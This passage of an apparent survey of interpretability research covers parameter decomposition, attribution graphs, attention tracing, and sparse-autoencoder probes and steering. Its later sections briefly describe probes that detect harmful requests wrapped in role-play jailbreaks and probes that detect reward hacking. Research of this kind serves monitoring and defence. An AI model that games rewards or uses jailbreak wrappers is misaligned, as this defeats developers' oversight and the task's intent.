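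They also looked for latents that match several latents in a larger dictionary, which is a more direct sign of splitting. This was true of 57% of the latents in the small per-layer transcoders and 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run. I would give this less weight than the flat count, because VPD's subcomponents may have few matches of any kind. Across runs with different random starts, the average similarity between a VPD subcomponent's writing direction and its closest counterpart was 0.48, just below the 0.5 cutoff for a match. For whole subcomponents, which include both reading and writing directions, it was 0.28. Transcoders trained layer by layer reached 0.81, but those trained on the output scored 0.44, slightly below VPD's 0.48. VPD runs therefore seem much more consistent in how many subcomponents they find than in which ones. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network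 may have many equally faithful decompositions.

### Attention spread over several heads

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, but several heads can share a computation. VPD can detect this because it decomposes the query matrices of all the heads in a layer as one large matrix, and does the same with the key matrices. A query subcomponent reads one direction in the residual stream and can write to every head.

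The attention score in head h is then a sum over pairs of a query subcomponent q and a key subcomponent k:

score(i, j) = Σ (v_q · xᵢ)(v_k · xⱼ) Sʰ(q, k, i − j)

The first two factors measure how strongly the current token i and the earlier token j activate the pair. The last is a number computed from the weights. It depends on the head, and on the distance between the tokens because the model rotates queries and keys according to their positions.

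The clearest example is attention to the previous token. In the second layer, one head places about 60% of its attention on that token, but other heads also attend to recent tokens. A researcher would normally label the first head the previous-token head without examining the others. VPD found one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively, whose interaction is strongest at short distances in several heads.

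Ablating the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while ablating any other query subcomponent had no visible effect. This is the best evidence that the heads share a mechanism. The weights alone are weaker evidence, because VPD can merge six heads' queries into one subcomponent with no extra penalty whenever they read the same direction.

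The heads seem to copy different information from those recent tokens, because the directions they read overlap about as little as those of random matrices. One possible reason is limited capacity, since each head handles only 128 dimensions of a 768-dimensional stream. The researchers call this evidence weak.

The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to the last boundary in the text, at different distances in different heads. Someone studying whole heads would see this behaviour mixed with the first.

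Another pair shows that a subcomponent can respond strongly to a token without being causally important there. One query subcomponent responds strongly to most forms of "is" and similar verbs, but it usually matters only after "it", "there" or "here", because only these words activate the keys it interacts with. The mechanism is crude and often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. This error could be predicted from the pair's interaction at long distances.

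The paper goes on to trace how the model chooses a pronoun and closes a bracket, and to edit one subcomponent by hand.

### Tying weights to activation features

In September 2026, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, proposed a different way to choose among the many possible decompositions. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), trains a sparse autoencoder and a weight decomposition together. Each latent of the autoencoder controls one rank-one subcomponent, which is on when the latent is active and off otherwise:

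ŷ = Σ g_c (v_c · x) u_c, where g_c is 1 if latent c is active and 0 if not

One loss trains the latents to reconstruct the residual stream, as in an ordinary SAE. Another trains the active subcomponents to reconstruct the matrix's output, Wx. This second loss therefore provides a training signal at the matrix, whereas VPD's signal must propagate back from the model's final output through all the later layers.

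They compared ASPD with VPD on one matrix from each of three models. They also included a transcoder treated as a weight decomposition, in which the direction that switches a subcomponent on is also the direction it reads. The scores below are for intruder detection, where guessing gives 0.20:

| Matrix | ASPD | Transcoder version | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, MLP input, first layer | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
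| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, attention output | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

VPD is at or near chance on the two larger models. Ignoring causal importances below 0.1 raised its score to 0.53 on GPT-2 but only to 0.22 and 0.26 on the larger two. Also adding ASPD's local loss raised those two scores to 0.38 and 0.34, which supports the idea that a distant learning signal is part of the reason VPD scores poorly.

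Cao and colleagues ran the VPD baselines themselves, and their comparison may understate what VPD can do. They used the same loss weights on all three models, although VPD's inventors say the weight on causal importance is very sensitive and usually needs tuning for each model. They also tested a version that adjusts this weight automatically to reach a target sparsity, but it did no better. They trained on 2 billion tokens, compared with about 13 billion in VPD's original test.

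A second test deleted subcomponents from the weights to change a chosen feature, as measured by a separately trained SAE. On Qwen3-8B, deleting the subcomponents that ASPD linked to a feature concentrated the change on that feature 6.7 times as well as deleting random ones. For VPD the ratio was 0.9, slightly worse than random. Even with ASPD, only about 5% of the total change fell on the intended feature, and the rest was spread over the other features.

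### What scales, and at what cost

VPD's inventors tested it on a small model, and even there it takes a lot of compute. The network that predicts causal importance is itself a transformer, with eight layers and a width of 2,048. These dimensions imply roughly 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. The inventors expect larger models to need a larger network, and deeper models to need more search steps to find the harmful masks. They suggest decomposing a model only for a narrow set of texts, which could take much less compute. So far, there is good evidence that VPD works on a four-layer model and some evidence, from a rival group, that it fails on larger ones without further changes.

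ASPD runs on larger models partly because it drops the requirements that made parameter decomposition distinctive. Its subcomponents don't have to sum to the original weights or be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues tried adding losses that enforce these requirements to the transcoder version and found that they mostly hurt. For example, a simplified ablation loss cut its GPT-2 score from 0.54 to 0.18. They acknowledge that the ablation loss prevents splitting, and leave adapting it to future work.

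Without that loss, ASPD would allow the four-direction solution described earlier, because the output is exactly right when only the matching subcomponent is switched on. ASPD therefore probably shares the weaknesses of sparse dictionaries, including a dependence on how many latents the researcher chooses. The transcoder version's slightly higher score on Qwen3-8B also suggests that much of ASPD's success comes from its sparse dictionary.

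The evidence for ASPD on whole models is limited to GPT-2 small, where Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 matrices into 442,368 subcomponents. They looked for a well-studied circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Deleting one pair of query and key subcomponents largely suppressed the attention pattern of a head known to be part of that circuit. Some subcomponents were less specific than the known mechanism. One, for example, was for "the token after a name" instead of "the token after John". The decomposition is also much bigger than the model, with 16 times as many numbers as the original for each attention matrix. About 2,300 subcomponents are active at each token position across the model.

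## Tracing how one answer is computed

Neurons, latents and subcomponents are candidate parts of a model's computation. To explain a particular answer, researchers must also find which parts produced it and how information passed between them. They start from a prompt and the model's predicted next token, then look for a circuit, a set of parts and connections that accounts for the prediction.

### From a prompt to a graph

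Nearly all the methods follow the same steps. Researchers choose a kind of unit, such as whole attention heads, dictionary latents or weight subcomponents. They run the prompt and score how strongly each active unit affected each later unit and the output. They prune the resulting graph, because even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Then they change some of the units in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

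The usual score for a connection from a source unit s to a target unit t is the source's activation multiplied by a gradient:

score(s → t) = a_s × ∂(reading of t)/∂a_s

The gradient is the rate at which t's reading changes when s changes slightly. To score only the direct connection, researchers hold all other units fixed.

Suppose S has an activation of 3. It feeds T directly with a weight of 0.5, and also feeds a unit M with a weight of 2. M subtracts 1, applies a ReLU, and feeds T with a weight of −0.2:

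M = ReLU(2 × 3 − 1) = 5

T = 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.5

The direct scores are 1.5 for S → T and −1 for M → T, which add up to T's reading of 0.5. If M is free to change, the gradient from S to T is 0.5 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.1, so S's overall score is 0.3. But removing S lowers T by 0.5, to zero. The overall score is too low because the gradient calculation treats M as if it could fall below zero, where the ReLU stops it.

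The error can be far larger in attention. Suppose a head attends to only two positions, with scores of 7 and 0, so it places 99.9% of its attention on the first. If one unit supplies the whole 7, removing it would lower this share to 50%, but its gradient score predicts a drop of less than one percentage point.

### The indirect-object circuit

Early work treated whole attention heads as the units of analysis. The best-known example is the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2022) identified 26 heads in this circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Some of them detect that "John" has appeared twice. Inhibition heads use this information to make later heads attend less to "John", and "name mover" heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it.

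To test the circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over similar sentences containing other names. The circuit alone kept 87% of the model's original margin, the difference between the scores for "Mary" and "John". When they ablated the name movers, other heads took over much of their function.

The 87% depends on the test as well as the circuit. Miller and colleagues (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that such figures are very sensitive to seemingly minor choices about how to ablate the rest of the model.

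Naming a head after its role in one task is also risky. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reviews cases where heads turned out to do more on general text. One of the inhibition heads suppresses copying of earlier tokens much more broadly. Another head, which researchers had identified as predicting the next item in a series, also copies, makes comparisons and produces acronyms. A circuit of whole heads can therefore include the right heads for one kind of sentence and still give a misleading account of what those heads do.

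### Dictionary latents as units

Latents are finer units than heads. Marks and colleagues (2025) built sparse feature circuits by inserting SAEs into a model and estimating how much each latent affected a chosen measure, such as the margin between two answers. Testing every latent separately would be slow, so they used gradients to estimate all the effects in parallel and kept the latents whose effects exceeded a threshold.

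Their graphs also contain error nodes, which represent what the SAEs failed to reconstruct. Shi and colleagues report that removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupts the model. The interpretable features in such a circuit therefore work only together with error nodes that nobody has interpreted.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, at Anthropic, used cross-layer transcoders instead, which let them trace connections through the MLP layers. They trained them on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. For each prompt they build a "local replacement model" in three steps:

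1. Replace the MLP layers with the transcoder.
2. Add the transcoder's error back at every layer and token position.
3. Freeze the attention patterns, and the amounts by which the model rescales its vectors, at their values from the original run.

The only nonlinear step left is the threshold at which each latent switches on. A latent's reading is then exactly the sum of its incoming connections, each equal to a source's activation times a fixed weight. The resulting attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the possible output tokens. Error nodes feed into other nodes but have no inputs, so a researcher can't trace an answer back past them.

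The local replacement model always gives the same output as the original, but only because of the added errors. Without them, and with attention running normally, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model predicted the same top token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. To exclude easy prompts, Ameisen and colleagues kept only those that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence.

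Pruning also removes part of the explanation. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the most influential nodes comes from latents in the graph rather than from errors or pruned nodes. For one acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, the default of 55 nodes scored 0.70, and 27 nodes scored 0.58.

The same procedure works with neurons, but in Ameisen and colleagues' tests, neurons did substantially worse than transcoders on every measure, even when the researchers zeroed weak activations to make the neurons easier to interpret. This conflicts somewhat with the 2026 finding, described earlier, that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs.

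### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The clearest traced case is in the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first compute that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas, or it might have stored a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

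The researchers sorted the latents in the graph by hand into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". The "Dallas" group feeds the "Texas" group. The word "capital" activates a group that promotes names of capitals, and this group and the "Texas" group together promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use both this shortcut and the two-step route.

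To test this, the researchers inhibited each group in the original model by setting its latents to a negative multiple of their usual activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected the group for capitals in general, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the group for capitals made the model complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

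Swapping the state provides better evidence for the intermediate step. The researchers identified the latents for California using a matching prompt about Oakland. They then inhibited the "Texas" latents and activated the "California" ones in the Dallas prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". The swap should not have worked if the model had relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin.

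The checks on the intermediate groups are weaker than they look. When Lindsey and colleagues intervene, they hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects on latents before that layer agree with the graph by construction. They therefore treat changes in the model's answers as the most important evidence. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which also makes the checks more likely to succeed.

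Across many pairs of latents, one latent's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first in the original model. When the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Over more layers the two models diverged, especially in the size of the effects, so the graphs are more reliable for neighbouring steps than for long chains.

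Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. One failure was a request for malware disguised by scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph didn't show why the model refused.

The graph also leaves out inactive latents, even when the answer depends on them. Haiku has "can't answer" latents that familiar names suppress, and it answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because these latents are inactive. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

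Other groups have since built their own versions. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features, describes open libraries that make attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3-4B and other models. Outsiders can run these models, so they can check the method themselves.

### The missing half of attention

Freezing the attention patterns keeps the arithmetic simple, but the graphs then don't show why the model attended where it did. They include the OV products but omit the QK products, both described earlier for single heads.

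Ameisen and colleagues give an example of an induction head in a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". Their graph for the next token shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the head attended to that position because "Aunt" came before it. A simple 2021 analysis of a two-layer model explains more than this graph does.

The gap matters more for multiple-choice questions. When asked what year World War II ended, Haiku picks option B, which is 1945. The graph traces this answer to the letter B in the prompt and omits the step where the model identifies 1945 as correct. The researchers found three latents that fire on correct options and affect the answer, but they could only partly reconstruct how attention uses them.

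An attention score is harder to divide up because it is the product of two vectors, a query and a key. *decomposing the qk circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* points out that fitting a separate dictionary to each vector would show which concepts a layer uses, but not how the query's concepts interact with the key's. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, therefore explain attention through interactions between features and add the results to attribution graphs.

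Query-key transcoders take a similar approach. nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, trains one sparse dictionary to produce the queries of every head in a GPT-2 layer and another to produce the keys. If query latent i writes along uᵢ and key latent j along vⱼ for a given head, the attention score between two positions is

score = ⅛ Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ) + terms from the constants

Suppose a query latent for "Aunt" has an activation of 4, a key latent for "the previous token was Aunt" has an activation of 2, and their directions have an inner product of 3. This pair adds 4 × 2 × 3 / 8 = 3 to the score. After the softmax, this multiplies the position's weight relative to the others by about 20.

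In nuppal's dictionaries, 10 to 20 latents are active on each side, which gives each head 100 to 400 pairs for every two positions. The full plan also uses transcoders for the values and the MLP layers, so that every part of GPT-2 has a sparse replacement. Errors in the reconstructed attention would then add to those of the MLP transcoders.

Another difficulty is that several heads may share one behaviour, as VPD found for attention to the previous token. To address this, Anthropic researchers introduced multitoken transcoders, described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, in which each latent has its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. The OpenMOSS research group instead replaces attention layers with sparse units. Neuronpedia offers graphs built with these units for Qwen3-1.7B, and the graphs also list the pairs of query and key features that made each unit attend to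 a position.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) isolates one feature at a time without a dictionary, by contrasting the statistics of queries and keys under different conditions. The method finds how many dimensions the feature occupies and where they lie. The paper applies it to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. Because the researcher has to choose the feature in advance, the method is better for testing a hypothesis than for finding one.

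Further training can make the model's own attention sparser. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that in GPT-2 with sparse attention, 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads accounted for 90% of the attribution score. But the resulting graph describes the altered model, which may compute its answers differently from the original.

### A pronoun and a bracket in weight subcomponents

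VPD decomposes attention and MLP matrices in the same way, so its circuits can show why the model attends to a position. Bushnaq and colleagues score a connection between two subcomponents as activation times direct gradient times the source's causal importance. Unlike Anthropic's graphs, theirs require gradients through attention, and the researchers warn that the scores can be badly wrong when attention is concentrated on one position.

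Their first case is "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the four-layer model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the circuit, they kept the subcomponents fixed and searched for the fewest that preserve this prediction while withstanding both random and adversarial masks. This left 150 subcomponents, with two main pathways:

- Subcomponents in the first MLP layer respond to "princess" as female. Attention in the last layer carries this information to "lost", mainly as part of the model's general habit of attending to the previous token. Ablating one output subcomponent on this path changes the top prediction to "his".
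- Other subcomponents detect the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely.

One subcomponent on the first pathway also responds in scientific contexts, so the units aren't always clean.

When the researchers dropped the requirement to withstand random and adversarial masks, they needed only six subcomponents, nearly all from the same two pathways. The two circuits give "her" very different probabilities depending on how much of everything outside them stays on:

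| Circuit | Everything else off | Everything else randomly masked | Everything else adversarially masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

With everything else turned off, both circuits give "her" a higher probability than the full model does. This is a warning sign, because it means the omitted parts normally lower that probability. The small circuit is enough to produce "her" but doesn't show how the model suppresses other continuations. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the earlier work on circuits, which ablated everything outside the circuit in one fixed way, as the test of the indirect-object circuit did.

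Even the larger circuit is incomplete. Its probability of 0.443 is below the model's 0.586. The search for harmful masks also ran for only four steps, and longer searches did far more damage in the benchmark described earlier.

For the matching prompt "The prince lost his crown", the researchers found 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 in the princess circuit at the same positions. The pathway for femaleness was absent. The main subcomponents carrying information from "prince" were less specific and fired in both male and female contexts. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only the six subcomponents of the small prince circuit, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model defaults to "his" unless something indicates a woman.

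The bracket case involves more attention. Given "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. The circuit has 158 subcomponents, and two in the later MLP layers are especially important for choosing an angle bracket. Ablating one lowers the probability to 0.158, ablating the other to 0.243, and ablating both to 0.046. The model then ranks other closing symbols, such as ")", higher, so it still represents that something is open.

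Information about the opening bracket reaches "v" in stages. Attention in the second layer carries some of it there through general patterns of attention to recent tokens and formatting boundaries. In the third layer, that information helps produce a query that specifically matches an opening symbol. An attribution graph with frozen attention could not show this step, because the information from one layer affects where the next layer attends.

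Ablating the second layer's attention output subcomponents at "v" lowers the full model's probability of ">" to 0.015. In the circuit, the same ablation lowers it to 0.021 under adversarial masks, but leaves it at about 1.000 when everything outside the circuit is off. Someone relying only on this last test would conclude that the second layer's attention is unnecessary.

### From one prompt to a general account

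Bushnaq and colleagues argue that graphs like this one, including their own, do not explain the computation. They show how strongly one part influenced another on one prompt, but not the function that connects them. In the small example above, the scores 1.5 and −1 add up to T's reading, but they don't show that M switches off when S falls below 0.5. Nobody could work out the model's answer from the graph alone, even on the same prompt.

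They add that accurate explanations of single prompts may not combine into a general explanation. In an extreme case, someone could invent a separate component for every text in the training data, each built to reproduce the model's output on that text. Every explanation would be short and accurate, but together they would form a lookup table that revealed nothing about the model. VPD's strict ablation rule, described earlier, is meant to exclude this.

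The best reply from the dictionary side is that transcoders separate what depends on the prompt from what doesn't. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives the example of a latent for Polish surnames that helps activate a latent after the MLP layer. An experiment on one prompt can show that this happens there, but not whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether Polish ones always do. With a transcoder, a researcher can read the weights from all the earlier latents to the later one, and these weights are the same for every prompt.

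To trace how Haiku adds, Ameisen and colleagues ran it on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the latents active on at least ten of them. Most of the weights between these latents made sense. For instance, latents for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed latents for numbers ending in 5, while other latents estimate the size of the sum. Interventions on 36 + 59 mostly agreed with the weights. Suppressing the latents for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9. But suppressing those for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6.

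This general account covers one narrow skill. Outside such a domain, interference weights are a serious problem. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports that in Haiku, the two latents joined by a virtual weight often never fire together in millions of tokens. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the source's average activation when the target is active. A weight of 2 scores zero if its source is never active with the target, and a weight of 0.1 scores 0.5 if its source averages 5 when the target is active.

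The adjusted rankings are much easier to read, but they again depend on the text. They also miss inhibition. If one latent always prevents another from firing, the two are never active together, so the weight between them scores zero however important it is. The weights also leave out all effects that pass through attention.

The reply also doesn't address the fact that the weights belong to the transcoder rather than to the original model. For a prompt that pairs cities with countries, transcoders trained separately on each layer showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this into a single early step. That makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model builds up the answer gradually, the graph misrepresents how the model computes it.

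Dictionaries currently give better general descriptions, but they describe a substitute model. VPD's subcomponents come from the original weights, though its inventors have only begun to study the functions that connect them. Neither approach has explained a whole language model well enough for someone to calculate its answers from the explanation.

### When an intervention works by another route

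All these methods rely on interventions, which can change the answer through a route the model does not normally use. In Lamsiyah and colleagues' three-entry example, based on work by Makelov and colleagues, the edit copied a signal from an entry the model ignores into one that is normally idle.

MLP layers create many opportunities for this illusion. When a layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, its output matrix discards at least three quarters of the dimensions of the neuron activation space. Activations along any of the discarded directions may still vary with the concept.

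Copying the entries separately exposed the illusion in the small example, and the same control works here. Researchers can split the direction into the part that the output matrix removes and the part it passes on, then repeat the edit with only the second part. If the effect disappears, the original edit depended on a signal that normally doesn't affect the model's output.

Researchers can test a longer circuit by blocking the proposed route. In the Dallas case, they could swap "Texas" for "California" while holding the latents that promote "Sacramento" at their original activations. If the model still answered "Sacramento", most of the swap's effect would have to bypass the proposed final step. Holding other latents fixed instead would test whether the proposed route is enough on its own.

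Unnatural edits are a concern here too, because the inhibition tests set latents to negative values, which they never take in these transcoders. Lindsey and colleagues also found that some swaps needed stronger activations than others, and that those swaps replaced Texas with something other than a US state. They suggest that the features for these replacements fit less naturally into the circuit. A swap that works only with unusually strong activations is weak evidence that the model normally computes the answer that way.

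Redundancy causes the opposite error, making a component look less important than it is. Other heads in GPT-2 took over when the name movers were ablated, so a simple ablation test would have made the name movers seem fairly unimportant. Researchers can detect this by holding the later heads at their original outputs during the ablation, or by ablating both groups together.

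## Using decoded features to detect, steer and audit

Researchers can measure fairly easily whether a tool catches harmful prompts or changes what a model writes about, whereas it is hard to tell whether a traced circuit is right. A fair test compares the tool with the simplest method that has the same information. For detection, that could be a classifier trained on the model's activations using labelled examples of the concept, and for steering, it could be a prompt asking the model to write about baseball. Dictionaries have mostly done worse than these simple methods. They look more promising in audits, where nobody knows in advance what to look for, but there are fewer good comparisons for audits.

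### Detecting a concept that someone can label

A linear probe learns a direction p from labelled examples and flags an input when p · h is large. A sparse probe uses the activations of a few latents instead. Recall that h = b + Dz + e, where e is the part the dictionary fails to rebuild. If dᵢ is the column for latent i, the linear probe's reading is

p · h = p · b + z₁(p · d₁) + z₂(p · d₂) + … + p · e

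The linear probe can use every latent and the reconstruction error. A sparse probe with five latents can use only those five, though it can weight them freely. With plenty of clean training data, we would therefore expect the linear probe to do at least about as well.

Sparse probes seemed more likely to help when training examples are few or mislabeled. A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights, so it can easily fit chance patterns in such data. A probe that uses only a handful of meaningful latents is less able to do so.

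In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes, mainly on Gemma 2 9B, with scarce examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test texts that differed from the training texts. SAE probes won on some datasets, but any method will win sometimes if it is tested on enough of them. The researchers therefore asked whether adding SAE probes improved a toolkit of standard methods. They found no combination with SAE probes that consistently beat one without them.

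Their follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes a recurring pattern in which SAEs looked promising until the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline, and then the advantage disappeared. For example, when a concept may appear anywhere in a text, an SAE probe that pools latents over all the tokens has an advantage over a linear probe that uses only the last one. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that much of this advantage went away when the linear probe could also pool over tokens. The post also warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for usefulness on tasks like these, which is a problem for a field that has compared dictionary designs largely on reconstruction.

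### Harmful intent and new jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test on a task with more practical importance, detecting whether a user was asking for something harmful. They trained probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B using 4,046 examples, and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources.

They made the task harder by adding text to the harmful requests. Some additions were jailbreaks, which try to get a model to comply, for example by having it play a role. The request is still harmful, even if it no longer looks harmful. Other additions made the request harmless, for example by asking only how many words it contains. The test set used additions of both kinds that had not appeared in training.

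The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new data. The best single latent did worse. Probes with five or more latents were nearly perfect on data like the training data but lost accuracy on the new data. The researchers had expected these sparse probes to generalize better than the linear probe.

The team also considered whether poor dictionaries caused the gap. The original Gemma Scope dictionaries had not been trained on the chat model's own responses, so the team fine-tuned them on conversations. This clearly improved the single-latent probes but did not close the gap. The team could not determine the cause. Gemma may not represent harmful intent as one concept, in which case the linear probe is detecting a mixture of many, or the concept may exist but be absent from the dictionary.

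The dictionaries did help expose a problem in the training data. Sparse probes showed that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, for instance in whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before running the comparison. This also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have relied on them, so the final scores slightly understate what the dictionaries contributed. The team thinks it could have found the problem without the dictionaries, given more time.

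Sam Marks, who led the work on sparse feature circuits, objected that the experiment does not test the quality of SAEs. He argued that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might not produce better classifiers, because the test relies on the assumption that a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts. He thinks this assumption could have been true but that the arguments for it were weak. He thinks a fairer test of interpretability would let a person use the labels to choose which latents the classifier can use.

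This objection limits what the experiment shows about whether dictionaries find real features, but it does not make dictionaries more useful for detecting harmful intent. In the same exchange, a DeepMind researcher said the probing result alone would not have changed the team's direction. Attempts at other tasks, including unlearning, had also failed, and problems such as absorption and missing features kept coming up. The successes tended to be niche. One of the better ones used latents to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a simple concept that a dictionary probably captures easily.

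The team responded by giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) described a broader move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on them directly. It did not abandon dictionaries, and released the Gemma 3 collection described above, also in December 2025.

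Probes have become a standard way to monitor for a known behaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Goodfire built them to run in real time and at scale. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so its choice of probes suggests that the case for using them on known behaviours is fairly strong.

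### Detecting without labels

A trained probe is not a fair comparison when labelled examples are unavailable. Shone and Dunlap tested whether a model's own MLP neurons could serve as detectors in this situation. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using three kinds of information about each one: the passages that activate it most strongly, an automated description, and a J-lens readout of what it writes. The chosen neurons detected harmful text without further training.

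In the open-weight models tested, these neurons generally did better than keyword search or similarity search, which also need no labelled examples. They usually did worse than classifiers trained on labels, which is roughly what we should hope for from a method with less information. They could plausibly be useful in the first hours of an investigation, before anyone has assembled a dataset. This advantage may not last long, because a language model can easily write or label a few hundred examples, and a linear probe trained on those would be the natural next method to compare.

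### Steering towards a concept

Steering changes a model's activations while it writes, in order to change what it writes. With a dictionary, a researcher usually fixes one latent at a high value α and leaves everything else alone, including the reconstruction error:

h′ = h + (α − z_f) d_f

Here z_f is the latent's ordinary activation and d_f is its column. Steering has no effect if α is too low and makes the text incoherent if α is too high.

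AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, scores both kinds of failure. The model gets an ordinary instruction, such as a request for a poem, and has to work in an unrelated concept. A second language model rates the result 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any one of them is zero. Suppose we try three strengths:

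| Strength | Fluency | Instruction | Concept | Ordinary mean | AxBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Moderate | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| Too strong | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 0 |

Wu and colleagues found that prompting a model to include a concept steered it much better than the alternatives did. Steering with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also did worse than other simple baselines and than LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model's weights.

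The labels were probably part of the problem. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, point out that the benchmark relied on labels a language model had written for the latents. They instead took labels from Stack Exchange, where users tag their own posts. A latent gets the label "baseball" if it is active on a large share of the tokens in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely active on other posts. After dropping rare tags and latents with little direct effect on the output, they kept the 50 best matches from each of eleven forums.

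They then steered Gemma 2 9B's chat model at layers 17 and 32. They tried 20 values of α from 100 to 575 and chose the best one for each latent on separate examples, whereas Wu and colleagues had used a single value for all latents. On several forums, the scores reached the level Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, but prompting was still better.

The result shows that some latents steer much better than the benchmark had suggested. It is weaker evidence that dictionaries have caught up with LoRA, because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA scores from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher on the Stack Exchange labels than on the old ones, possibly because the new labels are simpler, so LoRA might have scored higher too. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose concepts for which the dictionary had a good latent. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular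 concept may find that no latent matches it.

When Jørgensen and Hansen gave their selected latents the old labels back, those latents still steered better than randomly selected ones. This suggests that the procedure works partly by finding latents that are good for steering, apart from any improvement in their labels. Filtering by direct effect on the output helped only modestly, even though the rest of the procedure relies only on when a latent fires, which doesn't guarantee that the latent causes anything.

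Jørgensen and Hansen consider it somewhat unfair to compare steering with prompting, since developers train chat models to follow prompts. This objection matters when testing whether latents have causal effects, but not to a user who only wants a particular output, such as a poem about baseball. They call steering "controlled damage" and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

### Steering with a plain difference

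Steering with average activations is a fairer baseline for dictionaries than prompting, because it also acts on activations. To make a model answer in Spanish, for example, a researcher can subtract its average activations on texts in other languages from its average activations on Spanish texts. Adding this difference to the model's activations should push it towards Spanish.

CLaS-Bench, a 2026 benchmark by Gurgurov and colleagues, compares this plain-difference method with an SAE version on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It scores whether the model answers in the requested language and whether the answer is relevant. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that the plain-difference method scored 84.5 and the SAE version 42.3.

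The gap is large, but the dictionary may not account for all of it. The plain method used layer 20 and the SAE version used layer 25, because the two had different layers available, and the researchers selected the settings for each separately. A change made too late in the model leaves fewer layers to act on it. A fair test would run both methods at the same layer, with the same search over steering strengths.

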